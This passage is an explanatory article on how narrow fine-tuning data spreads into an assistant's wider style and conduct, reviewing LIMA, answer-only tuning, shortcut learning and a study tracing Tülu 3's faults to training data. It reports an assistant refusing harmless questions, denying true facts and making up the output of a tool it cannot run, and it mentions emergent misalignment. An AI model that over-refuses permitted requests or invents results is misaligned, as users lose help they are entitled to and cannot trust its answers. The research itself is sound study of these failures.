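# How narrow fine-tuning data spreads into an assistant model's general style and behaviour

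## How fine-tuning sets an assistant's way of answering

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a much smaller, chosen set of data. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and their customers often use it again to give that assistant a house style or a specialty. It tends to cause spillover, which is any change outside the topics, prompts or contexts of the training. A model may change its wording, layout or even behaviour on questions unrelated to the new examples. For example, ChatGPT began putting goblins and gremlins into its metaphors, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to the training of one optional personality. Researchers disagree about why spillover happens.

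### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues documents but has no settled habit of answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) compares a base model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both gave the correct name, George W. Bush. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties, while Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on a Llama 3.1 base, gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

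Part of the change is in formatting. A chat template arranges every conversation as a script with a system prompt for standing instructions (such as "talk like a pirate"), the user's turn, and a header announcing that the assistant speaks next. Special marker tokens separate these parts. Because the script ends right after the assistant header, the most likely continuation is an assistant's reply, and the model writes until it produces the marker that closes the turn. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early setup that turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant just by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

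Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes the arrangement reliable. Developers assemble demonstrations, each pairing a prompt with an answer to imitate, and the model learns to reproduce the answers token by token. SFT adjusts the model in smaller steps than pretraining does. Lambert gives the peak learning rate of OLMo 2, an open model, as 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Some developers use SFT only to teach format. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses it to teach a model to put its reasoning and its final answer inside the right tags, so that later training can locate them.

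In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred sort of answer more likely. This changes how answers look. Lambert prints two replies to one question from successive training stages of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The SFT version wrote plain paragraphs. After preference training, the model gave much the same information at greater length, with numbered points and bold labels.

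In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers instead of learning from supplied ones. A scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's comparisons, so preference training and RL overlap in practice. *Select and Improve* (2026) compares the two objectives: SFT maximises the log-probability of the answers in the dataset, while RL maximises the expected reward of answers the model samples.

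Tülu 3's training used about a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and ten thousand RL prompts. Fine-tuning the finished assistant on a few hundred examples adds one more, very short stage of SFT.

### What the loss rewards

SFT lowers a single number, the loss. For a prompt x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

or, in words, minus the sum of the log-probabilities that the model gives to each answer token, with the prompt and the earlier answer tokens in view. The system prompt and the user's words serve as input only. Developers mask them out of the sum, so the model gets no credit for predicting the question.

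Every answer token contributes a term of the same form to the fine-tuning loss, which doesn't distinguish tokens that were part of the intended lesson from those that weren't. Someone who writes demonstrations to teach a friendly tone will also, without thinking about it, favour certain spellings, keep sentences to a certain length and never mention certain topics. Matching any of these habits lowers the loss, just as matching the friendly tone does.

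A model can reduce its total training loss more by learning a phrase that recurs across a dataset than by learning a fact that appears once. Suppose that every answer opens with the same few words, and that the model at first gives this opening a probability of 0.02. The loss on the opening is then −ln 0.02, or about 3.9 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). If training raises the probability to 0.6, the loss falls to about 0.5 nats. The reduction is ln(0.6/0.02) = ln 30, or about 3.4 nats, in each example, and about 680 nats over 200 examples. The same rise from 0.02 to 0.6 for a fact that appears in only one answer reduces the total loss by about 3.4 nats.

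*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) measured the loss on individual tokens in a set of long worked solutions. Before any SFT, about 55% of the tokens already had a loss below 0.1, and the high-loss minority supplied most of the training signal. Perfectly predicting a token with a loss of 0.1 lowers the total loss by only 0.1, so learning one stock opening lowers it as much as perfectly predicting 34 such tokens. Everyday answers may have a different distribution of losses, but much of their text will also be easy to predict from what precedes it.

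SFT also tends to push the model hardest towards wording it gives a low probability. *ProFit* (2026) proves, under a technical condition on the network, a lower bound on the size of the update, and this bound rises as the model's probability for a token falls. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, reach a similar result by rewriting SFT as a form of RL. In their version, the reward for matching the given answer has a hidden weight of one divided by the answer's probability, which is 50 for wording at 0.02 and less than 2 for wording at 0.6. They present this as a theoretical interpretation of the ordinary SFT gradient. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) seems to point the other way. It argues that syntax and stock phrases take up most of the training because they are so common, and that they outweigh the rarer words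 that the meaning depends on. Both arguments suggest that a verbal habit such as a signature opening should be among the first things the model picks up, because it is common in the data and the model gives it a low probability at the start of training.

RL also reinforces whatever a high-scoring answer happens to contain, but on average it does not reinforce a habit that appears equally often in good and bad answers. SFT has no bad answers for comparison, so it reinforces the habit every time it appears.

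The loss includes the probability of the friendly opening after prompts in the dataset, but not after any other prompt. The same parameters compute both probabilities, so changing one can easily change the other, and the loss neither rewards nor penalises this spillover.

### Style and conduct

Response style is how an answer is presented, including its length, layout, vocabulary, tone, opening and closing. Conduct is what the model does in the answer, such as refusing, agreeing, deceiving or using a tool. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinction. It defines linguistic form as the choices that shape an answer's presentation mostly independently of its meaning, including function words, sentence structure, punctuation, headers and bullet points.

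An assistant's style and behaviour can vary separately. Lambert reports an experiment in which Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned into several personalities and each was asked where to buy steroids. The sarcastic, caring, casual, protective and poetic versions all declined, each in its own voice. The content of the answers did change a little. The original model had only declined to help, whereas the sarcastic version mentioned legal supplements and the protective one offered to say more about legal alternatives.

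A workable test is to rewrite the answer in another voice while keeping everything it asserts, advises and does. Whatever the rewriting can change is style. Some common habits straddle the line:

- *Hedging.* A "perhaps" here and there is style. An answer that wraps a well-established figure in so many qualifications that the reader can't tell what the figure is has withheld something, and that is conduct.
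- *Flattery.* "Great question" is an opening. Telling somebody that a bad business plan is a good one is agreement with a falsehood, although the same cheerful vocabulary may serve for both.
- *Bluntness.* Lambert illustrates tone with two replies to a person who is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply says to practise the slides a few times and stop overthinking. The warm one suggests a single run-through, then picking one or two points to get across, then rest. Lambert means these as a contrast of style, but the advice differs too.

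The last case is probably the most typical. People who write in a different tone tend to say somewhat different things, so a dataset assembled for its tone will usually also demonstrate particular behaviours.

### In what respect data is narrow

A fine-tuning dataset can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. Its examples may all concern one topic, such as cookery or computer code. Its prompts may also all be of one kind, such as single polite questions of about ten words, with no follow-ups, complaints or pasted documents. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding dataset whose prompts use unusually formal vocabulary. A model trained on it may learn to treat formal language as a signal for code.

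Fine-tuning data can also be narrow in style, even when it covers many topics. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, rewrite human answers to programming questions while preserving their meaning. They then measured the lexical variety of each answer (the ratio of distinct words to total words). Its standard deviation across answers was 24.2 for the human answers and 8.2 for the rewritten ones. They also measured how surprising each answer was given its question, and the spread of that measure did not change. The rewriting had therefore made the style more uniform while leaving the content about as varied as before.

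Finally, the training context may be narrow. If every demonstration uses the same system prompt, the model is trained on answers only in that setting, however many topics they cover. Removing the system prompt later takes the model outside its training context, even if the topic stays the same.

### Two hundred cookery answers

In an invented example, somebody writes 200 cooking questions and answers by hand and fine-tunes an assistant on them, with no system prompt. All the answers are warm, short and bulleted. The one about a split custard opens with sympathy and the reassurance that it happens to everyone, gives three bullets of about ten words, and ends with good wishes for the next batch. This dataset is narrow in every sense described above.

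A fine-tuning set of 200 answers is large enough to matter. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned models on 50 demonstrations of a single trait, such as cooperation or spitefulness, and found shifts in that trait and in others they had not targeted. An assistant fine-tuned on 200 warm, brief, bulleted cookery answers will therefore very likely answer new cookery questions in the same style. It is still unclear how it will reply to a user who writes that their mother died last week, or who asks whether they owe tax on a flat they let out for part of the year.

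At least three rules fit the 200 examples perfectly:

- *Answer cookery questions so.* The replies about the bereavement and the flat stay as they were before the fine-tuning.
- *Answer everything so.* The bereaved user gets a sympathetic line and three bullets. So does the landlord, and since three short bullets leave little room for exceptions, a rule about style has now produced a tax answer that may mislead.
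- *Be this sort of person.* A kind, practical home cook would probably not send bullets to somebody in mourning, so the warmth carries over and the layout doesn't. Asked about tax, such a person might offer a friendly guess, or admit to not knowing, even though the assistant could have answered correctly the day before.

Many other rules also fit the training data, such as "answer short questions this way" and "answer this way whenever there is no system prompt". All these rules give the same probabilities on the training prompts, and therefore the same loss, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Murray and colleagues observe that post-training data demonstrates that a behaviour should occur but seldom specifies all the conditions under which it should. Which rule the model learns must therefore depend on what it had learned before or on how training changes its parameters. The model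 also does not have to learn a single rule. A warm tone could spread to every subject while bullet points stay limited to recipes, and either could appear in only a fraction of answers.

There are four explanations of how fine-tuning sets an assistant's way of answering. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Li and colleagues take from a 2023 paper known as LIMA, pretraining has already supplied the knowledge and ability, so a small, consistent set of good answers only has to select the style in which the model delivers them. Murray and colleagues argue that the model ties each behaviour to whatever prompt features accompanied it in the data, whether or not anyone intended those features to matter. Marks and colleagues hold that training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of character who would have given it, and that this character then appears in every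 conversation. OpenAI's account of the goblins fits a fourth explanation, that all contexts share one default, so training under one condition also shifts the model's behaviour under the others.

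## The view that a small set of good answers is enough

A base model can already write a recipe, a letter of condolence and a tax guide, each in roughly the right style, because its pretraining text contained many examples of each. If fine-tuning only makes one style of answering the default, a few careful examples should be enough to turn the model into an assistant. Narrow examples should also do little harm, because they would leave the model's knowledge of other kinds of writing in place.

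These two claims need separate evidence, because a small dataset can still cover many topics, as the one in the best-known experiment did.

### A thousand varied examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, alignment (turning a base model into an assistant) teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users", meaning which few of its many ways of writing to use. They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough.

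To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMa 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 400 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but answers in a uniform style so, for instance, they discarded Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and began many of their own answers by acknowledging the question.

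Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's DaVinci003. Those three models are long out of date. The comparison with Alpaca 65B, which was fine-tuned from the same base model on 52,000 demonstrations, is more informative, and the workers still tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

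A few extra examples made LIMA much better at conversation. Its 1,000 original demonstrations were all single-turn, and Zhou and colleagues graded 45.2% of its replies in ten test conversations as excellent. They then added 30 dialogues, ten of their own and 20 edited from Stack Exchange comment threads. The share of excellent replies rose to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty dialogues could hardly have taught the model to hold a conversation from scratch, so it probably had most of that ability already.

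In another trial, the researchers added six training examples with a prescribed structure, such as a product page with named sections. LIMA could then write a marketing plan under the headings a user asked for, although its training data included no marketing plans. This evidence is thinner, since the researchers tried only a few questions and printed two of the results.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the data for a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers improved with more varied prompts, but not with up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples worked better than training on 2,000 from wikiHow, where every prompt is a "how to" question, although the two sources also differ in other ways. LIMA is therefore good evidence that few examples can be enough, and if anything it is evidence against using narrow ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists*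 (2026), a teaching text that still recommends the method, also advises using fewer but more diverse examples, to reduce the risk of bias from overly specific ones.

### Answers without questions

If a base model can already match answers to questions, developers should be able to leave the questions out of training. An, Kim and Kim (2024) did this in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* and called the method Response Tuning. They trained base models on answers alone, so the models learned to predict each token only from the earlier tokens of the answer. The models received no instructions until test time.

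Three student raters judged answers to 805 instructions. For Llama 3.1 8B, they accepted 5% of the untuned model's answers, 87% after training on LIMA's answers alone, and 93% after training on LIMA's questions and answers together. Models trained with the questions were better at choosing a numbered list where the task called for one, and at meeting detailed requirements. For example, one prompt asked for exam questions, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. A model trained on answers alone put the keywords first and used commas.

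Fine-tuning may not even be necessary. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports that a well-designed prompt with a few examples closes much of the gap between a base model and a tuned one. An and colleagues deleted the example questions from such a prompt and got similar scores.

The researchers also tested refusals by mixing 500 of them into 1,000 LIMA answers, without the requests that had prompted them. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, then refused 72% of unsafe requests, compared with 24% without the added refusals. Its refusal rate for harmless requests with similar wording rose only from 14% to 20%, so the model had mostly learned by itself which requests to refuse. The method was erratic, though, as Mistral 7B refused 60% of unsafe requests after training with 100 refusals and only 41% after training with 500.

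Response style did not correct itself in this way. An and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had tidied and made friendlier. The model could still explain how to make a French omelette, but it did so in one compact paragraph, like the news passages. This is to be expected, because the training examples contained no questions that the model could have linked the style to.

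### Training on poems and asking for recipes

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence that a narrow style can stay confined to the context in which it was taught. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, they repeated the answer-only experiment with LIMA's data on two base models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. A language model then compared the results with those of the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA, with an adjustment for length. Answer-only training reached a win rate of about 43%, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the untuned models won less than 5% of comparisons.

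Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer to an instruction a higher probability than a good answer to a different instruction in 80.4% of pairs. After SFT, it did so in 77.4%. The base model could therefore already match answers to instructions. Presumably it fails to answer because it gives an even higher probability to text that isn't an answer, such as another request.

Hewitt and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on a single kind of task. The poetry set, for example, paired 571 poems with prompts of the form "Write a poem called X". A poem is a bad answer to almost any other request, so a model that had learned to answer everything with a poem should have won very few comparisons.

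| Training data | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| LIMA answers without questions | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |

All the single-task sets except chess produced models that could answer general questions. A model trained only on poems would still write a recipe when asked for one, and it dropped the poetic style when the instruction was very unlike its training prompts. The chess models answered almost everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened partly because the opening moves are so predictable.

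A model trained on maths data kept to the notation and layout of its training answers when a new instruction scored as very similar to the training prompts. On most other instructions it answered normally, except that it still ended with four hash signs and a whole number, as the training answers did. A model trained on recipes likewise began its answer about the names of US states with a hyphen, because every recipe in its data had opened with a list marked with hyphens. Most of the style stayed with the task, but short, constant features like these, which SFT reinforces in every example, spread to other answers.

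To find out why such different datasets all work, Hewitt and colleagues tried to get the same effect from rules written by hand. They left the base model unchanged and adjusted its probability for each possible next token w after a text x:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · exp(r(w, x))

Here r is the sum of the scores that three rules give to the token:

- The marker that ends the answer gets a score of 15 × (answer length)/250, so stopping becomes steadily more likely.
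- Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. "I" gets −5 and "should" gets −6, while bullets, heading signs, line breaks and the exclamation mark get +1.
- Any token that the answer has already used gets −1.5.

A score of −5 divides a token's weight by about 150, and a score of +1 multiplies it by about 2.7. With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons, slightly more than it won after training on poems. Removing any one rule lowered this to between 10.4% and 16.3%. The rules contain no facts and no examples of good answers, so a base model must already be quite close to following instructions. Training on poems could easily make the remaining change by accident.

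The poetry result's implications for a finished assistant are less clear. Hewitt and colleagues started from base models, which had no assistant style, so they could not observe whether narrow training displaces one. Their poetry prompts all had the same wording, which made the task easy to recognise, and verse clashes with most other requests. Warmth and brevity suit almost any answer, so a model should be much less likely to drop them when the topic changes. The experiment could also have missed weaker spillover. Hewitt and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, so they would probably not have noticed if training had raised the chance of a verse answer from zero to 10%. Nobody would predict from these results that training on narrow harmful examples can lead to broadly harmful conduct, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

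### Were the judges rewarding style?

Most of these results depend on which answers a judge prefers. A judge who likes a certain style will find that a small amount of training in that style greatly improves a model's answers.

In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) found that a crude selection rule could match LIMA's careful curation. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest answers from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written demonstrations, and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on them. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model in 46.3% of comparisons with a Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on LIMA, preferred the LIMA model in 28.3%, and called the rest ties.

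Zhao and colleagues made a good case that GPT-4 didn't favour their model just because it likes long answers. Their model and the LIMA model wrote answers of similar length. When they forced models trained on other Alpaca selections to write at least 150 tokens, the judges still preferred their model. They also asked people to compare their model with one trained on all of Alpaca, ignoring length, and people chose theirs in 71.0% of 425 comparisons.

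Other features of style could still have swayed the judges. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the 1,000 long answers, with instructions to preserve the content and suggestions such as adjusting the level of detail, adding bullet points or changing the wording. Training on the rewritten set raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a model as judge, from 3.16% to 6.00%, while its answers became slightly shorter. Some of the added detail may have been useful, but presentation probably accounts for much of the gain. LIMA's tests on the smaller model had a similar weakness, because ChatGPT graded those answers from 1 to 6 and the description of the top grade called for headings, bullet points or numbered lists.

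Zhao and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which models learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers. Human and machine judges rated these models nearly as highly as ChatGPT, but the models did no better than their base model on standard benchmarks, and sometimes did worse.

Style is less likely to raise a model's score on tests with fixed correct answers. On a group of knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, Zhao and colleagues report an average of 53.1% for the base model, 55.9% after training on LIMA and 56.4% after training on the rewritten long answers. These small gains are consistent with the idea that the training taught the model little new. However, in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning kept rising along a power law as they added examples. They called the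 hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". A forum critique, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objects that LIMA's evidence included no benchmark tests.

### Newer tests of the hypothesis

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of an assistant's training is superficial. They took the base version of Llama 2 and retrained only its last layer, which converts the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token, to imitate the chat version's probabilities. This removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as the full training had, and recovered on average 78% of the improvement in truthfulness and 58% of that in mathematics.

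One of their examples shows that the last layer could not supply correct arithmetic. Asked for the total cost of some pastries, the altered model set out its working much as the chat version did, but it added $204, $160 and $330 and got $894 instead of $694.

Chen and colleagues' results make it hard to assume that a superficial change is harmless. They could make a model refuse dangerous requests with a shallow change, so such changes can affect conduct. They also report that training on LIMA made Llama 2 7B less safe than the untuned base model, raising its harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63, while the chat version scored 1.00. Only 13 of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations show how to handle a malicious or toxic prompt, so the model may mainly have learned to be forthcoming.

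The most recent test makes the hypothesis more precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

This is the length of the shortest program P that reaches performance δ using the model. The program may contain training examples, new parameters or a prompt, so these ways of adapting a model can all be compared by length. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but would need a very long one without it. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the shortest programs they found.

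For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes. Once the developers had trained the model further, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same level. This helps to reconcile LIMA with Raghavendra and colleagues' power law, since a little information can produce most of the improvement while the rest requires much more.

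*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the hypothesis as a dominant perspective. The hypothesis has held up well in explaining where an assistant's abilities come from and how little data is needed to bring out many of them. The stronger claim, that training after pretraining changes only format, looks wrong.

Neither version shows how far a narrow style will spread. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure success on the chosen task, but a short program can still change every answer a model gives, as the four-word system prompt "talk like a pirate" can. *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025) addresses the question more directly because it starts from a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Training on prompts of one pattern, such as "Create a legal document to ...", improved the model's answers to prompts of that pattern but generally made it worse at following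 other kinds of instructions.

### The cookery assistant

On this view, 200 cookery answers are plenty to teach the assistant a way of answering cookery questions, and they should leave its replies about the flat and the bereavement mostly unchanged. At around 55 words each, the answers come to roughly 70 kilobytes of plain text, less than half of the 151 kilobytes in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments.

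Hewitt and colleagues' results make this outcome believable, since neither question is much like one about a split custard. The results also suggest what kind of habit might carry over from the training data. Their maths model kept printing hash signs after answers that had nothing to do with maths, and the cookery assistant might similarly end its message to the bereaved user with cheerful good wishes.

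The prediction is less certain for brevity, because a short tax answer doesn't look out of place. But if fine-tuning has changed only how the model answers, the landlord should be able to get the missing exceptions by asking for a full answer.

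## The view that models learn accidental patterns in the data

Murray and colleagues argue that many of an assistant's strange behaviours come from accidental patterns in its training data, which the model has learned too well. They treat leftovers such as the hash signs that Hewitt and colleagues' maths model kept printing as more than the minor nuisance they would be if fine-tuning only selected a style.

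The argument starts with how developers assemble the data. *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) lists 19 sets that together supply the model's 939,344 supervised fine-tuning prompts. One set has 107,276 coding prompts, another has 64,312 maths prompts, and a third has 10,983 prompts meant to teach the model when not to comply with a request. The developers chose sets to improve particular skills and adjusted the mixture according to test results. But each set also has patterns that nobody chose, such as a recurring layout or an unusual vocabulary.

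Murray and colleagues call these sets chunks and the resulting problem chunky post-training (post-training is all the training after pretraining). If surface features of a prompt indicate which chunk it came from, they also indicate what sort of answer is likely to follow. A model can therefore lower its loss by relying on these features, even when they have nothing to do with what the user wants.

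### Shortcut learning

Image classifiers have the same weakness. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the shapes appeared in other corners, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned where the shapes were instead of what they looked like.

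Geirhos and colleagues call such a rule a shortcut, because it works on data like the training data and fails when conditions change. They also describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and used each hospital's pneumonia rate to predict whether a patient had the disease. More data often doesn't help, because a larger collection tends to have the same regularities, such as most cows standing on grass.

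Language models can take shortcuts based on grammar. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on sentences linking pairs such as Paris and France. Each kind of relation, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own grammatical pattern. The 13-billion-parameter assistant scored 0.94 at completing the pairs in the pattern it had learned for them, but only 0.40 in another relation's pattern. It still scored 0.93 when the researchers kept the right pattern but replaced key words with their opposites. This is an extreme case, since pattern and subject matched perfectly in the training data, which is rare in ordinary datasets.

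A wrong rule is harder to notice in an assistant than in an image classifier, because people often don't agree on which prompts call for code, sympathy or a correction.

### How the researchers find and trace a fault

Developers usually discover the full range of these faults only after release, when many people are using the model. Murray and colleagues wrote a search program, SURF, to find them earlier. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models.

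The researchers first describe a fault in a rubric, for example telling users that they are wrong when they are right. SURF has a large pool of short descriptions of prompts, such as "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from Tülu 3's training data. In each round it draws up to five descriptions at a time and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all, typically making 360 prompts. The model under test answers these, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it breaks the rubric. SURF keeps the prompts with the highest scores and gives each description a the weight

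w(a) = Σⱼ sⱼ · 1[a ∈ Aⱼ]

which is the sum of the scores sⱼ of all the kept prompts whose descriptions Aⱼ include a. The next round draws heavily weighted descriptions more often. The scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds.

Another program, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data. As preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF then sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups of similar meaning. When the researchers give it a faulty answer, it goes through four steps:

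1. One model describes the answer in ten ways without seeing the rubric, and another picks the three descriptions most responsible for the fault. (A single model that saw the rubric tended to offer useless descriptions, such as "didn't follow instructions".)
2. For each of the three, TURF finds the 1,000 descriptions of training answers that are closest in meaning.
3. It looks up the prompts that belong to those answers and counts how often each group of prompt descriptions appears.
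4. It describes the user's prompt in the same way and reports the feature whose group has the highest count as the suspected trigger.

In one example, a user asked for an explanation of mergesort, a sorting method, in ten words or fewer and without code. The model gave a long answer full of code. The feature "mentions a programming concept" had a count of 847 out of 1,000, compared with 312 for mentioning Python and 3 for using Korean.

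TURF doesn't adjust its counts for how common a feature is in the data overall, so a very common feature could score highly without causing anything. The result is best treated as a lead to follow up.

### The cues Tülu 3 learned

Murray and colleagues could trace faults in Tülu 3 because its developer, Ai2, had published the training data. One fault was that the model answered questions about language with code when the questions contained elaborate words. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of these uses are in CodeAlpaca, a coding set that supplies about 11% of the prompts. TURF gave elaborate vocabulary a count of 831 out of 1,000.

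A maths set called NuminaMath caused a more harmful fault. About 23% of its prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths sets. Given the sizes of the sets, about 99% of the maths prompts with LaTeX must come from NuminaMath. Sympy, a Python module for algebra, is used in 65% of NuminaMath's answers. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so when it imitates these answers it sometimes makes up the module's output.

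To test the link, the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another maths collection without changing their meaning. The model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong. The habit persisted through RL on maths problems, which is surprising because that stage rewards only correct answers.

Layout had a similar effect. Tülu 3's data includes extraction tasks, in which the model finds information in a passage. The prompts for these tasks contain phrases like "You will be shown" and "Context:", with expected answers such as "YES" or "No". The researchers put 1,500 logical reasoning questions into this layout without asking for short answers. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving one word instead of working through the problem, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, hardly changed, so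 the layout probably didn't make the questions harder.

The language of a prompt can also be a cue. When Tülu 3 was asked in English how many planets there are, it named all eight and explained what had happened to Pluto, but when asked in Malay, it gave the number in a single sentence.

A very small group of examples can cause a fault. Tülu 3's developers at Ai2 wrote 24 prompts about the model's identity and repeated each one ten times. After filtering, 220 were left, or about one in every 4,300 training prompts. Tülu 3 learned from them that Ai2 had made it, but it sometimes said that Ai2 had also made Claude, Anthropic's model. The developers had filtered the data to remove certain keywords, such as "OpenAI", and this may have removed examples that credited other models to the right companies.

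Tülu 3 also learned to deny true facts. It learned this from examples in CoCoNot, a dataset that Brahman, Kumar and colleagues created for *The Art of Saying No* (2024) because they thought models should sometimes decline safe requests. In about 250 of the examples, the user asks when someone invented something that they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answer corrects the mistake. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he hadn't. Similarly, in several training examples the assistant declined to give technical details of the iPhone 13, and Tülu 3 learned to refuse all sorts of harmless questions about that phone. Brahman and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning an assistant directly on CoCoNot could make it refuse too often.

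Some faults have a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned an accidental pattern in its training data. In one training example, a parent asks how to get a child excited about reading, and the response is a short story about a boy called Alex. The data contains many examples like this, which nobody would want a model to learn from. When the researchers asked Tülu 3 similar plain questions, it replied with fiction about 8% of the time.

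### Removing examples and adding balancing ones

TURF shows that a cue and a behaviour occur together in the training data, but this doesn't prove that those examples caused the model's behaviour. The model could have learned it in pretraining or from other examples. Adding LaTeX to a question provides better evidence because it shows that the cue changes the answer, but it doesn't show which training examples made the model sensitive to LaTeX. To find that out, the researchers had to retrain the model with only the suspected examples changed.

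For the questions about inventions, the researchers trained a series of models, varying the number of examples that reject false inventions and the number of new examples that answer questions about real ones. The models denied fewer true facts when the researchers removed rejections, and also when they added correct answers about real inventions. Since the rest of the data stayed the same, the change in these examples must have caused the improvement. All the models still rejected more than 90% of false inventions, so they kept the behaviour the rejections were meant to teach. Adding correct answers also lets a developer keep the original examples.

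Murray and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a harmless habit of Tülu 3, which often ends its maths solutions with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in more than 100,000 training examples, and it follows 93% of the prompts that have parts numbered 1 and 2. When they removed the phrase from all the training answers, the model never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. When they mixed answers with and without the phrase, how often the model used it depended on the mixture.

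Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same habit by starting with 10,000 training examples instead of a faulty answer. Using a tool that labels the concepts a language model represents internally as it processes a text, they found that maths, lists and LaTeX in prompts tended to go with "hope" in answers. The "hope" phrase came from a formatting instruction to the model that had generated the data. Tülu 3 had also begun to use it in answers to some coding questions, especially those with several parts and a character. So even a habit with a clear cue can spread to a new subject if prompts on that subject share some of the cue's features.

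Murray and colleagues retrained models for only these two habits. Their explanations of the other faults are plausible, and the cue clearly matters in the LaTeX and layout cases, but they did not test these explanations by removing the suspected examples.

### Commercial models in late 2025

Murray and colleagues also used SURF on the commercial models of late 2025, which newer models have since replaced. They looked for five faults: using code unnecessarily, using maths unnecessarily, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, contradicting a user who is right, and refusing a harmless request. For each model and fault, they counted how many of the 75 prompts the search produced led to the fault.

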